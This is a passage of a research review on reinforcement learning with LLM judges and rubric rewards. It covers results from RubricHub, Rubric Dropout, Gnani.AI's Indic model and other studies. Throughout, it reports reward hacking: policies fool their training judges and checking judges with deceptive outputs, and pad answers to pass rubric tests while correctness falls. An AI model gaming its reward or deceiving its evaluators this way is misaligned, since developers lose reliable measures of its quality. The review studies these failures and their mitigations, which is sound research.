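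Training against direct judges and training against reasoning judges both led to reward hacking. Policies trained on direct judges fooled only the judge they trained on, while those trained on reasoning judges also fooled the judge that was supposed to check them. The second failure is arguably worse for a developer. A check with a stronger judge would have exposed the first, but both that check and a well-known benchmark would have rated the second a success.

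A judge that imitates the large model's reasoning may also inherit its weaknesses, so responses that fool the judge would fool the large model too. This would explain why the imitation stage mattered so much. It might also explain the result with GPT-4.1, since OpenAI made both models. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so success with one judge doesn't always transfer to others.

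Reasoning judges may still have provided better training for the first several hundred steps, before deceptive outputs became dominant. People would have to read the earlier outputs to find out, because GPT-OSS-120B's scores can't settle the question.

### Evidence that rubric rewards help

Several studies report large gains from training on rubric scores. Their results are easier to trust when the final test has known answers, because a persuasive but wrong answer is still marked wrong.

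Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, in relative terms, than a policy trained on direct 1-to-10 ratings. They also compared several sources of reward on a separate set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
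|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as a reference answer without a rubric, and combining them added about 4 points. Model-written rubrics based on reference answers did as well as the physicians' rubrics, while model-written tests did less well on RubricBench.

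But GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so any policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would still have benefited from them in the final test. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which favors a policy trained to satisfy rubrics. The 7% figure for GPQA Diamond is more reliable because those questions are multiple choice.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of tests more cleanly, since it used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B, with and without them. A model wrote a checklist for each instruction, the judge scored two responses on every item, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learned to prefer the response with the higher weighted average. Where possible, a program checked items such as word counts. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and its loose version allows small formatting differences.

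| Source of preferences | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Judge without checklists | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Judge with checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |

Checklists turned a harmful source of training data into a useful one, but on the strict version of IFEval they only avoided the losses that every other source caused. The two reward models also show that a higher benchmark rank doesn't always lead to better training results. Skywork ranked 4th on RewardBench and ArmoRM 24th, but training on ArmoRM gave better results in two of the three columns.

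This study also gave the policy little chance to exploit the judge. All the responses came from the starting model, so training could not reinforce high-scoring behaviors that the policy developed later. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The fix was to add an item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context.

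Newer rubrics have brought larger gains. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, wrote rubrics for about 110,000 prompts and used them to train Qwen3-14B, first on the highest-scoring responses from other models and then with rubric scores as rewards. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so almost any sensible training would have helped. A fairer baseline is Qwen's own finished version with its reasoning mode off, which scored 46.7. The rubric-trained versions also beat it on IFEval (92.6 against 85.6) and GPQA Diamond (58.5 against 51.1), where only better answers raise the score. Li and colleagues trained a separate version for each of five domains, so no single model achieved all of these scores.

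The choice of judge mattered less than one might expect. After reinforcement learning, the HealthBench score was 60.3 with the small Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 66.2 with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A HealthBench score measures how well responses satisfy a rubric, and a policy can learn to satisfy rubrics without becoming more useful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this happens. The judge can give credit for tests that the response fails, or the tests can leave out something important. The study, which Gunjal coauthored, used two training judges: GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

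To detect the first problem, they measured how many of the tests that the policy had just learned to pass, according to its training judge, were unanimously rejected by a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, so by the end most of the policy's apparent progress at each step was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as passing a response that met only half of a two-part test or crediting a point that the response only implied. Writing one requirement per test, as Contextual AI advises, should prevent some of these mistakes.

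The second problem remained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a 7-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

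The likely cause is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can pass more of the inclusion tests by writing longer answers with more claims, but some of the extra claims will be wrong. Judges without rubrics were unreliable on RubricBench, where they tended to wrongly favor longer and more polished responses, but that bias can't explain this result because here they preferred the shorter ones. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, and no people compared the answers.

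These policies trained on RubricHub's rubrics, which casts doubt on how much of the HealthBench gain a patient would notice. That doubt doesn't extend to the gains Li and colleagues measured on GPQA Diamond and IFEval.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the tests at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Within a step, all responses to a prompt are scored on the same tests, which keeps their scores comparable. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on other benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8B policy.

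| Tests left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out tests slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score about 10 points higher than either dropout run had late in training. It is hard to know when to stop because the training judge's score keeps rising, and checking with Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as using GPT-4o mini.

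Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes fewer resources to measure. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the policy is learning to meet the rubric's standards without being shown them. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer can use this signal to tell when progress on the rubric has stopped, but not to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

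*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit each one.

### Training an Indic-language model

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a model that Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. Gnani.AI trained an experimental version against a judge on requests with no checkable answer. The judge reasons about two responses, scores both and ranks them. It got 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a judge about nine times its size, but nobody has checked it against the preferences of people who speak the Indian languages.

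Gnani.AI arranged 16 responses in a ring and compared only neighbors, which takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once first and once second, so position bias cancels out.

The policy gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark, 8.8 on MMLU Pro and 5.8 on GPQA Diamond. These benchmarks all have checkable answers, so the gains are good evidence that a judge's rewards can really improve a model, even on tasks the judge wasn't meant to train it for.

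The same training badly damaged other skills. The policy's scores fell by 24 to 38 points on questions that called for a short phrase copied from a passage. It usually still found the answer but wrapped it in a sentence, probably because the judge gave fuller replies higher scores in conversation. Translation suffered more. When the target language was English, the share of outputs in the Latin alphabet fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often just copied the source text. The policy did all this without needing to deceive the judge, by applying habits that scored well in one setting to others where they were wrong, and RM-Bench did not reveal the problem.

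A second failure came from a reward that Gnani.AI added itself. The judge did not receive the policy's hidden reasoning, so nothing controlled its length, and the team began to reward the shortest reasoning. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. A target length also failed. It cut reasoning by 60% and lowered scores on competition mathematics by more than 25 points. The team kept a version that penalizes reasoning only above a generous limit.

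Mixing in problems with checkable answers didn't help either. As in J1's training, a group of responses that are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. Such groups made up 35% to 49% of the groups for checkable problems, and dropping them shifted the planned 70:30 mix of judged and checkable prompts to about 80:20. Gnani.AI abandoned the run.

Using the model from before training against the judge as a teacher did work. The damaged policy wrote responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions and learned to match the earlier model's probabilities for each token. This recovered 81% of the losses, even though the prompts included no translation or passage questions. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but only a third of its gain on GPQA Diamond. It also lost 2.6 points on IFEval and 4.8 on grade-school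 mathematics in Indian languages, because the training moved all of its behaviors toward the earlier model's, including some that had needed no repair.
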